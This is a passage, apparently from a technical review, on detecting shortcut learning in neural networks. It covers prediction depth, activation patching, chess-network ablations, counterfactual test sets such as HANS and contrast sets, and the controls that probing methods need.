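The effect also occurs outside convolutional networks. A small vision transformer trained on artificial shapes with reliable textures scored 100% on ordinary pictures and 3.8% on conflict pictures.

### From an early decision to a shortcut

If networks learn cues first because they are easy to extract, we might also expect the cues to need fewer layers. That suggests a way to find shortcuts without knowing in advance what the cue is:

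1. A cue becomes a shortcut only if it is easier for the network than the intended feature.
2. Early layers settle easy features, and later layers settle hard ones.
3. So an answer that is already settled in the early layers rests on a shortcut.

The second step has good support. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced a measure called prediction depth. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are most similar to those of the image being tested, and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which that class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in all later layers. The network tended to learn images with a small prediction depth early in training, and the average depth was lowest for the datasets that seem easiest.

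In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They added a white patch to pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, in a different place for each character. The average depth fell from about 5 layers to about 1, and the network was right on only about 8% of pictures without the patch. Networks that detected pneumonia or Covid-19 from chest X-rays also reached many of their predictions in the first four layers. A method that highlights influential parts of a picture showed that those layers responded to areas outside the lungs, where images from different hospitals or collections differed.

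Another network, trained to detect collapsed lungs, had suspicious peaks in its early layers, some of which responded to chest drains. Doctors use these drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a drain is a cue for the disease. The network ranked a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random healthy one with probability 0.94 if the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, and 0.74 otherwise. The peaks appeared after a single pass through the training data.

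Murali and colleagues apply the third step of the argument only when the task is known to be hard, as reading X-rays is. They then treat an early peak as suspicious and look at what the early layers respond to. Without knowing that the task is hard, the step is invalid, because the intended feature may be easy too. In another of their experiments, each picture had one image above another, and only the lower one was the intended feature. When the lower image showed clothing (average depth 3.9) and the upper one a photograph (6.8), the network used the clothing, the shallower feature, and was right 99% of the time with the photograph blanked out. When the upper image was a handwritten digit (2.2) instead, blanking it out reduced accuracy to about 51%, which is chance.

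### Early comparisons and late preferences

Baldock and colleagues found that answers settled in early layers were more likely to be correct, and that the layer where an answer settles depends on both the task and the training method. When they kept the same images and questions but replaced the usual loss with one that does not reward large margins, the training images formed clear groups only in the last layers.

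A transformer can also perform a relational computation, such as comparing two objects, in its first layer. Take the red and blue objects again, with red as +1 and blue as −1, and suppose a first-layer head uses colour as both query and key. The left object's match score with itself is always 1, and its score with the right object is 1 if the colours agree and −1 if they differ. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to one, so the right object gets a weight of 0.5 if the colours agree and 0.12 if they differ. If the head carries a marker from the right object only, the amount that reaches the left position shows whether the colours agree. However, vision transformers that classify objects as the same or different tend to represent each object in earlier layers and compare them in later ones.

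Late layers can apply rules that involve no relations. Baldock and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of a set of training images. The network's early layers grouped these images with their true classes, and only later layers assigned them the false labels it had memorised. In Leela, too, late layers sometimes replace the right move with one that better fits a learned preference.

Later layers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one on new images. Baldock and colleagues chose 100 images that were easy to connect with their class when the network had trained on them, but hard to classify when it had not. The vote at the fourth layer was right for 98% of them, while the network's final answer was right for 25%. The selection favoured images that lose a correct early answer, so the figures don't measure how common such images are.

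### A cue that spreads through the network

Even a cue that enters in the first layers need not stay where it entered. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this with a form of activation patching. They paired each picture with a copy from which they had removed a cue, such as the background behind a bird. They then ran the original picture through the network and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

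W = (original score − score after the patch) / (original score − score of the copy)

If removing the background lowers the score for "water bird" from 6 to 2, and the patch lowers it from 6 to 3, W is 3/4, or 0.75. They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location.

In 80% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, the difference began to spread before W collapsed. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell below a threshold and stayed there, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. After that point, removing the cue from its original location no longer undid its influence. Wang and Lu then trained an add-on that reconstructs the activations at the cue's location before that point. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when the correction was always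 applied at the best single layer.

So we cannot conclude from a failed late patch that a network does not use a cue. Any information that attention or convolution moves elsewhere, including the result of a comparison, will also lose local control. In a standard vision transformer, which reads its answer from a separate summary position, W must reach zero by the last layer for any information. Wang and Lu did not test relational information for comparison, so we cannot use the depth at which W falls to distinguish a shortcut from a relation.

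### Skill and depth in Maia-3

Comparisons between networks or tasks change many things besides depth. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, kept the weights and chess positions fixed and changed only the rating that Maia-3 receives as input. The version of Maia-3 used has 23 million weights and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each.

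For each of four pieces (pawn, bishop, knight and rook), Litman took 500 positions from human games in which that piece could fork king and queen. The experiment ablated all 128 heads one at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the fork's logit. The causal centre of mass is the average layer, weighted by the size of those changes:

centre = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

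In the positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, the centre moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knights and by 0.52 to 0.55 for the other pieces. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating. When Litman shuffled the ratings within each position, shifts this large did not occur (p < 0.001).

The centre also moved deeper for other moves, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers for the best alternative to the fork and by 0.21 to 0.32 for blunders that leave a piece to be captured. Quiet moves that neither attack nor capture anything shifted deeper too. The alternatives and blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a move cannot explain the shift. Part of the shift is a general effect of the rating input, and forks add to it. In the full set of knight forks, the centre moved 0.85 layers, 0.51 more than for the best other move in the same positions.

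The extra shift did not increase with the amount of calculation a move seems to need. It was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for those in two and 0.12 for those in three, and indistinguishable from zero for sacrifices. Litman also cites a 2025 study by Hu, Zhou and Zhang, in which harder mathematics problems did not activate deeper layers of a reasoning language model.

Individual heads give some support to the idea that the result could be a change from a shallow cue at low ratings to a deep relation at high ones. One head in layer 2 attends to valuable pieces that stand diagonally near each other, in a pattern that varies little with the position. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 follow the knight's geometry more closely, and their effect grew four to eight times as the rating rose. At 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect for knight forks.

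But ablating the layer-2 head still changed the logit by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating. The centre of mass is a ratio, so it can move deeper just because later heads have larger effects. For example, if a layer-2 head's effect stays at 0.6 while a layer-6 head's effect rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the centre moves from layer 3.0 to 4.3. If the shallow head does carry a cue, Maia-3 uses that cue at 2500 as much as at 700 and adds other information to it.

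We also don't know whether the shallow head carries a cue. Litman suggests this as a possible reading, based on attention patterns in a single position, but a head that links valuable pieces to each other may already be doing something relational. The ablations do not cover the feed-forward parts of the network, and the centre does not distinguish heads that promote the fork from heads that suppress it. The experiment shows that the depth of the heads behind the same move can change with an input unrelated to the board, but not what those heads compute.

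Litman checked the shift with the logit lens by finding the depth at which the fork's logit passed 75% of its final value. This depth also rose with the rating, but the check is less independent than it looks, because a larger contribution from a later layer can raise the depth even when the earlier layers don't change. If layer 2 adds 1.5 to the logit and layer 6 adds 0.4, the logit passes 75% of its final value of 1.9 at layer 2. If layer 6 adds 2.0 instead, the final value is 3.5 and the logit passes 75% only at layer 6, although layer 2 still adds 1.5.

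The lens also shows only information that the output stage can use. A network may compute in an early layer that a knight attacks both king and queen, store the result in a form the output stage can't use, and convert it into a higher score for the move only in a much later layer. Through the lens, this would look like a late decision. The late jump in playing strength that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela is therefore ambiguous. The last three layers may do much of the calculation, or they may mostly convert results from earlier layers into a usable form.

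## Changing the input so that cue and relation disagree

Researchers usually start by changing the input, because the layer at which an answer forms does not show whether the network used a shortcut. They build test items on which the cue and the relation lead to different answers, then check which answer the network gives.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a knight move forks king and queen, and the cue is a crowded king. There are four kinds of position:

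| | Move forks | Move does not fork |
|---|---|---|
| King crowded | congruent | incongruent |
| King not crowded | incongruent | congruent |

In the example with the knight on e7, moving the queen from c8 to b8 removes the fork but leaves the king just as crowded. Taking away some of the pawns around the king removes the crowding but leaves the fork. Researchers call inputs edited this way counterfactual inputs. An edited board differs from its original only in the edit, whereas incongruent positions collected from real games would differ from congruent ones in many other respects.

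### Telling a mixture from a pure shortcut

Suppose crowding gives the right answer in 95% of the positions in an ordinary test. Three networks that work differently could then each score 95%. The first always uses crowding. The second always computes the relation but gets 5% of positions wrong, whether or not the king is crowded. The third uses crowding in 40% of positions and computes the relation in the other 60%, with the same 5% error rate.

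| Test | Crowding only | Mixture | Relation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (95% congruent) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Congruent items | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Incongruent items | 0% | 57% | 95% |
| Balanced (half of each) | 50% | 77% | 95% |

Let c be the share of items on which a network follows the cue, and r its accuracy when it works out the relation. Then:

accuracy on congruent items = c + (1 − c) × r

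accuracy on incongruent items = (1 − c) × r

The difference between the two accuracies is c. For the mixture, c = 0.97 − 0.57 = 0.40 and r = 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. This assumes that r is the same for both kinds of item. If the incongruent items are harder for some other reason, the difference overstates how often the network follows the cue.

The four cells also need separate scores. A network that always answers "fork" is correct in the two left cells, where there is a fork, and wrong in the two right cells, where there is none. Testing only positions with a crowded king would not distinguish this network from one that follows crowding, because both would answer "fork" every time.

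Accuracy can fail to show that a network uses a cue when the network adds the cue's influence to the relation's within a single item. Suppose the relation contributes 3 logits to the right answer's margin, and crowding adds 1 when it agrees with the relation and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. The margin is 4 on congruent items and 2 on incongruent ones, so the network is always right even though it uses the cue. Comparing the margins on the two kinds of item would reveal the cue's effect.

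### Hiding part of the input

A researcher can look for cues before editing any inputs by using a partial-input baseline, a network trained and tested without the part of each item that the relation depends on. If this network does better than always choosing the most common answer, the dataset contains cues.

The best-known examples come from natural language inference. A network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

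In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled about 53% of MNLI and 67.0% of SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often contradicted a premise with words like "nobody" or "no", and made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose or a cause. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The example in their instructions contained a similar pair, "animals" and "outdoors".

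In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the same approach on ten datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six. On one of them, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result for networks that were given both sentences (80.6%). On another dataset, where the two possible hypotheses replace a pronoun with the right or the wrong noun, it did no better than guessing.

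A high score for a partial-input baseline does not show that a network given the full input uses the cues. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got each item right. The best of three full-input networks scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. By the formulas above, this network followed the cues on about 21% of items and was right on about 92% of the rest. The 21% is probably too high, since some of the items the classifier got wrong may be difficult for other reasons.

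A low score from a network given only the hypothesis does not rule out shortcuts either, because some cues depend on both parts of the input. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Word overlap is therefore a cue, but a network without the premise cannot use it.

Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests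 that the language models share writing habits.

The same thing can happen with pictures. In RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles, a grid of shapes follows a rule and the solver chooses the missing panel from eight options. Each wrong option was a copy of the right one with one attribute changed. If the right panel shows a large black triangle, the others might show a large black square, a small black triangle or a large grey triangle. Most options are large, most are black and most show a triangle, so a network can find the answer without seeing the grid. A corrected version, I-RAVEN, splits the options evenly on each attribute it changes.

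### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for the cues that a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect. They suspected that networks trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise in one of three ways, and they had good reason to. For example, when an MNLI hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of its premise, the premise entails it in 1,274 cases and doesn't in 72, so answering "entailment" is correct about 95% of the time.

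Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For each heuristic, half of the pairs are entailments. The main network they tested was BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, which they trained further on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS.

| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where this is wrong | BERT when the premise entails the hypothesis | BERT when it does not |
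|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy varied within these categories. It got 39% of overlap items with a conjunction right, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

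HANS covers only half of the 2×2 table, because the cue is present in every item. A network that always answered "entailment" would produce nearly the same results on HANS. BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI rules out that explanation, since always giving one answer there would score only about a third.

A network might fail on these sentences because they are strange, which is harder to rule out. To guard against this, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that were plausible with every verb, and verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They also tested people on HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. The same population of crowd workers had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were on non-entailments.

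Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the pattern, but a network could produce it either by relying on word overlap or by answering "entailment" whenever it has trouble with a sentence. Testing the network on equally odd sentence pairs without the overlap would separate these two explanations, but HANS contains no such pairs.

### When a network passes for the wrong reason

McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT then scored 100% in all six categories. To find out whether BERT had learned to use word order properly or had memorised the templates, they left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those.

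BERT learned from other examples that "probably" cancels an entailment and "certainly" does not. But it also learned a new shortcut, probably that a passive premise means "not entailed". Before the additional training, it always accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". When the additional data contained passive sentences only as non-entailments, its accuracy on such pairs fell from 100% to 0%.

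Leaving out whole types of item and testing on independently written items are thus two ways to check whether a model passed by using another cue. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, with different vocabulary, the additional training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

A pass or failure on such a test also applies only to the trained network tested, not to every network of the same design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

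*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that, among the same 100 networks, those that do relatively well on HANS's overlap items and those that fail lie in separate basins (regions of weight settings with low loss). So training on the same data can produce at least two different solutions, and the ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

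### An argument test solved by the word "not"

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports an even clearer case. Each item in the task gives a claim, a reason and two warrants, assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

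BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. But when Niven and Kao gave it only the two warrants, its best run still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items. Choosing that warrant was right in 61% of those items.

They attributed the remaining six points to cues as well, because adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. That argument is weak, since gains from separate runs need not add up. Their other test is much stronger. They made a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. Every pair of warrants then appeared twice, and each warrant was right once. A rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly one of the two copies right, so it scores 50%.

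On this mirrored set, BERT averaged 50% and its best run reached 53%. Unnatural wording probably doesn't explain these scores, because most of the negated claims already occurred elsewhere in the dataset.

### Where newer language models stand

The results for BERT are old, but they still hold for that model. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained in the usual way scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the overlap items that are not entailments. *UNMASK* then looked for shortcuts automatically and trained BERT to rely on them less. Accuracy on those overlap items rose to an average of 54.3% over three runs, but with a standard deviation of 18.9 points.

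Researchers also use HANS with larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to test Llama-2, an open language model with seven billion weights, for the same blind spot. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI and found that a method based on written guidance about the task improved their HANS scores. Most of the gain came from the non-entailments, so ordinary training on little data had left the kind of errors the heuristics predict.

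These experiments don't show that the strongest models of late 2026 take the same shortcuts. Those models are far more capable than the networks tested here, and we should expect them to identify who paid whom in a seven-word sentence. But a high HANS score would be weak evidence of how they do it, because the test and its templates have been public since 2019 and may have been in their training data.

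Overlap may still have subtler effects on harder material. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models usually drew better inferences from metaphors in their original wording than from paraphrases, which shared fewer words with the hypothesis. But accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, and the comparison did not isolate overlap from other differences. The result therefore shows that overlap and accuracy are correlated, but not that the models rely on overlap.

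### Contrast sets

HANS tests for specific cues that researchers already suspected. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing the cue. Experts take an item from an existing test and make small edits that usually change the right answer. For example, the original item might pair two photographs with a true sentence saying that one of them shows two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, facing each other. Experts can make the sentence false by editing it to say that the dogs differ in colour, or by replacing one of the photographs. Such small edits should leave most of the original item's cues in place, whatever they are.

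Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. On the dataset with pairs of photographs, a leading network's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the edited items. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a network gets the original and all its edits right. For the photographs it was 30.1%. Each original had about two edits, so if the network's errors were independent of each other, it would get all three right in about 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611, or 29%, of cases. The low consistency therefore adds little to what the two accuracies show.

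A test of grammatical parsing is more revealing. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, but if "forks" is changed to "meatballs", the phrase describes the spaghetti. Gardner and colleagues edited 150 sentences so that such a phrase had to attach to a different word. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs.

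The parser therefore got exactly one of the two right in about 76% of pairs. We should expect this from a parser that ignores the content of the phrase and always attaches it to the same word. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the parser has a fixed preference about which word "with" belongs to.

To check whether the edits had just made the items harder or less natural, members of the team tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the networks' fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets. This shows that the edited items have clear answers, but not that an average reader would find them equally easy, because the people tested were researchers in the field.

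Gardner and colleagues recommend making the edits without consulting a network, since a set built around one network's mistakes mostly measures that network's weaknesses. Chess researchers edit boards on the same principle, though some let a program choose the edit. Even a careful contrast set can reveal a network's failures but can't rule them out, because, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can label every input close to the original.

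### Training on edited items

If edits can expose a shortcut, training on the edited examples might remove it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to change SNLI items only as much as needed to make a different label correct. For each sentence pair, the workers rewrote the premise once for each of the other two labels, and did the same for the hypothesis.

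A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer for the original pair and both revisions, because only the premise changes. If that answer is right for the original, it must be wrong for both revisions. If it is wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of them. A classifier that is right about 69% of the originals should therefore be right about 15.5% of the revised premises, which is half of the remaining 31%. Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%.

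BERT, trained on about 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, scored 90.4% on the originals and 54.3% on the revised premises. When it was trained on only 8,300 pairs, using mostly revised pairs instead of all ordinary ones raised its score on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered its score on the originals from 77.8% to 73.5%.

These revised test items came from the same editing process as the training items. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that such training carried over to other data no better than training on ordinary datasets of similar size, and sometimes worse.

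Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and a worker turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Training on this pair teaches a network that the verb matters, but it can also teach the network to ignore the other words, because they are the same in both versions. The network may then miss a contradiction made by changing "two" to "three".

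In a simple linear model, they prove that training on such incomplete edits can be worse than training on no edits when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the signal from all the features that really determine the answer. They found the same problem in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. After training on edits that only inserted words, it got 79.3% of new insertions right but only 55.0% of negation edits. Training on the same amount of unedited data gave 69.3% on negation edits.

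Editing can also create cues. Joshi and He found that the crowd workers' revisions strengthened the links between word overlap and entailment and between negation and contradiction, which earlier researchers had found in the original data. A network that does well on edited items may therefore be relying on the editors' habits. A partial-input baseline trained on the edits can check for this.

### Tests of relations that contain their own shortcuts

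CLIP is a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such networks distinguish who does what to whom. Their test, ARO, introduced in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, has more than 50,000 items on attributes, relations and word order. For each picture, the network has to choose the right caption over one or more altered versions. Leading models often behaved as if a caption were an unordered collection of words.

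The altered captions were also flawed, because some could be rejected without looking at the picture. For example, "The boy is playing in the park" became "The park is playing in the boy". In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 tests of this kind and found cues in most of them. On the relation items of one test, VL-Checklist, a network given only the captions scored 88.1%, while CLIP, which was also given the pictures, scored 64.1%.

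*Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning* (2025) describes SugarCrepe as a less biased version of an earlier test, with fluent and meaningful wrong captions written by language models. The captions were also filtered using models that judge grammar and common sense. Udandarao and colleagues still found that text-only networks could beat CLIP on SugarCrepe. The best of these networks averaged 82.4% to CLIP's 72.9%, and it scored 81.6% to CLIP's 69.2% on items that replace one relation with another.

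Length was one cue, because some of SugarCrepe's wrong captions add an object to the correct caption. A language model's total log-probability for a sentence falls with every additional word, and choosing the caption with the higher total was right for 92.0% of these items. Dividing the total by the number of words or word parts, which removes the effect of length, reduced this to 16.3%. Filtering failed because it removed only the cues that the filter could detect. One of the filter models averaged 52.7% on the finished test, close to chance, but two related models reached about 68% and a different language model reached 79.5%.

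A later version, SugarCrepe++, gives each picture a second correct caption in different words. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) prefers it because a network can no longer succeed on differences in wording alone. The second caption makes the test harder but may not remove every text-only cue. If the wrong caption is less plausible than both correct ones, a network could still reject it without the picture.

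Winoground, which is older and has only 400 items, avoids the problem by design. Each item has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog", and the network must match each caption to its picture. A text-only network ranks the same caption higher for both pictures, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Udandarao and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring, which gives credit only when the whole group is right.

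As in the proof about two colours, a network that only adds a picture score to a caption score cannot choose the right caption for both pictures, so a network that passes must combine picture and caption in some other way. It could still rely on a cue that links the two. For example, if photographers tend to place the chasing animal on the left, the network could match the order of the words to the order of the animals. An experimenter could test for this by flipping the pictures horizontally, which reverses the order of the animals but doesn't change which one is chasing.

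## Information a network holds but may not use

Editing inputs so that the cue and the relation disagree shows which answer a network gives, but not what it computes along the way. A chess network might compute that a knight is pinned but not use that information to choose its move. Probes can detect such information, but their accuracy is easy to misinterpret.

A linear probe takes a vector of activations h and computes

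p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns w·h + b into the probability p. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for positions with a pinned piece and close to 0 for the rest, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

Suppose a probe trained on a chess network's activations detects pins correctly in 95% of new positions. The network may compute the pins and use them, or compute them without using them. The probe may also have learned to compute pins itself, or pins may be so easy to read from the raw board that the network's layers added nothing.

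### Probes that do the work themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

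| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This probe also often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up signs of plurality and signs of a name separately, then combined them itself.

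A probe that makes the comparison itself is a serious problem for relational properties, because we want to know whether the network combines the information. A linear probe that reads the vectors of two coloured objects adds a separate score for each, and the proof about red and blue shows that no such sum can detect sameness. If the probe succeeds anyway, at least one of the vectors must already contain information about both objects. A bilinear probe, which multiplies numbers from one vector by numbers from the other, can detect sameness even if neither vector contains information about both objects. Hewitt and Liang used bilinear probes to find which word another word depends on grammatically, and testing such a probe on random tags for single words would not reveal whether it makes the comparison itself.

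A control is more informative when it reproduces the cue the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from language models' written reasoning to predict whether patching with those activations would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same point in the reasoning, which preserved this cue. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, so they had learned something besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

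### Comparing the network with its input

A chess network's input contains the whole board, and therefore every pin on it. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can contain more information about the pins than the input does. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) suggest thinking of layers as making information easier to extract. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains as much information as the original, but we can't see what it shows until we decrypt it.

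McGrath and colleagues set the pattern for probing chess networks when they tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned human concepts. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers took some concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. For every concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during training. The results show when in training and at what depth a concept becomes readable.

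One control trained the probe on the raw input, and another trained it to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from its input, so the layers had partly computed them. Many also became readable at about the same early point in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly.

An untrained network is a useful baseline because even random weights can help a probe. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384 activations, so a layer with random weights gives the probe thousands of arbitrary combinations of the input, some of which will be useful. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* reports that a linear probe scored 96.3% on parts of speech when an untrained network processed ELMo's word vectors, barely less than the 96.6% for ELMo's own second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained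 network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

The baseline can also vary from one property to another. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports F1 scores for probes of each square's contents. An F1 score reaches 1 when a probe finds every example without a false alarm. The scores for the opponent's knights were about 0.99 in trained networks and 0.48 in untrained ones. For empty squares, untrained networks scored 0.82, so a score of 0.8 would be well above the baseline for knights but slightly below it for empty squares.

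None of these comparisons shows that AlphaZero uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues went further and predicted the network's evaluation of a position from human concepts. Material was the most important predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. But they state that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

### Removing what the probe found

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT's ability to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the final activations, then removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the edited vector is

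h′ = h − (w·h)w

They repeated these steps until a new classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The score was this high because the word itself was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
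|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. However, BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about a point when the experimenters hid the word to be predicted.

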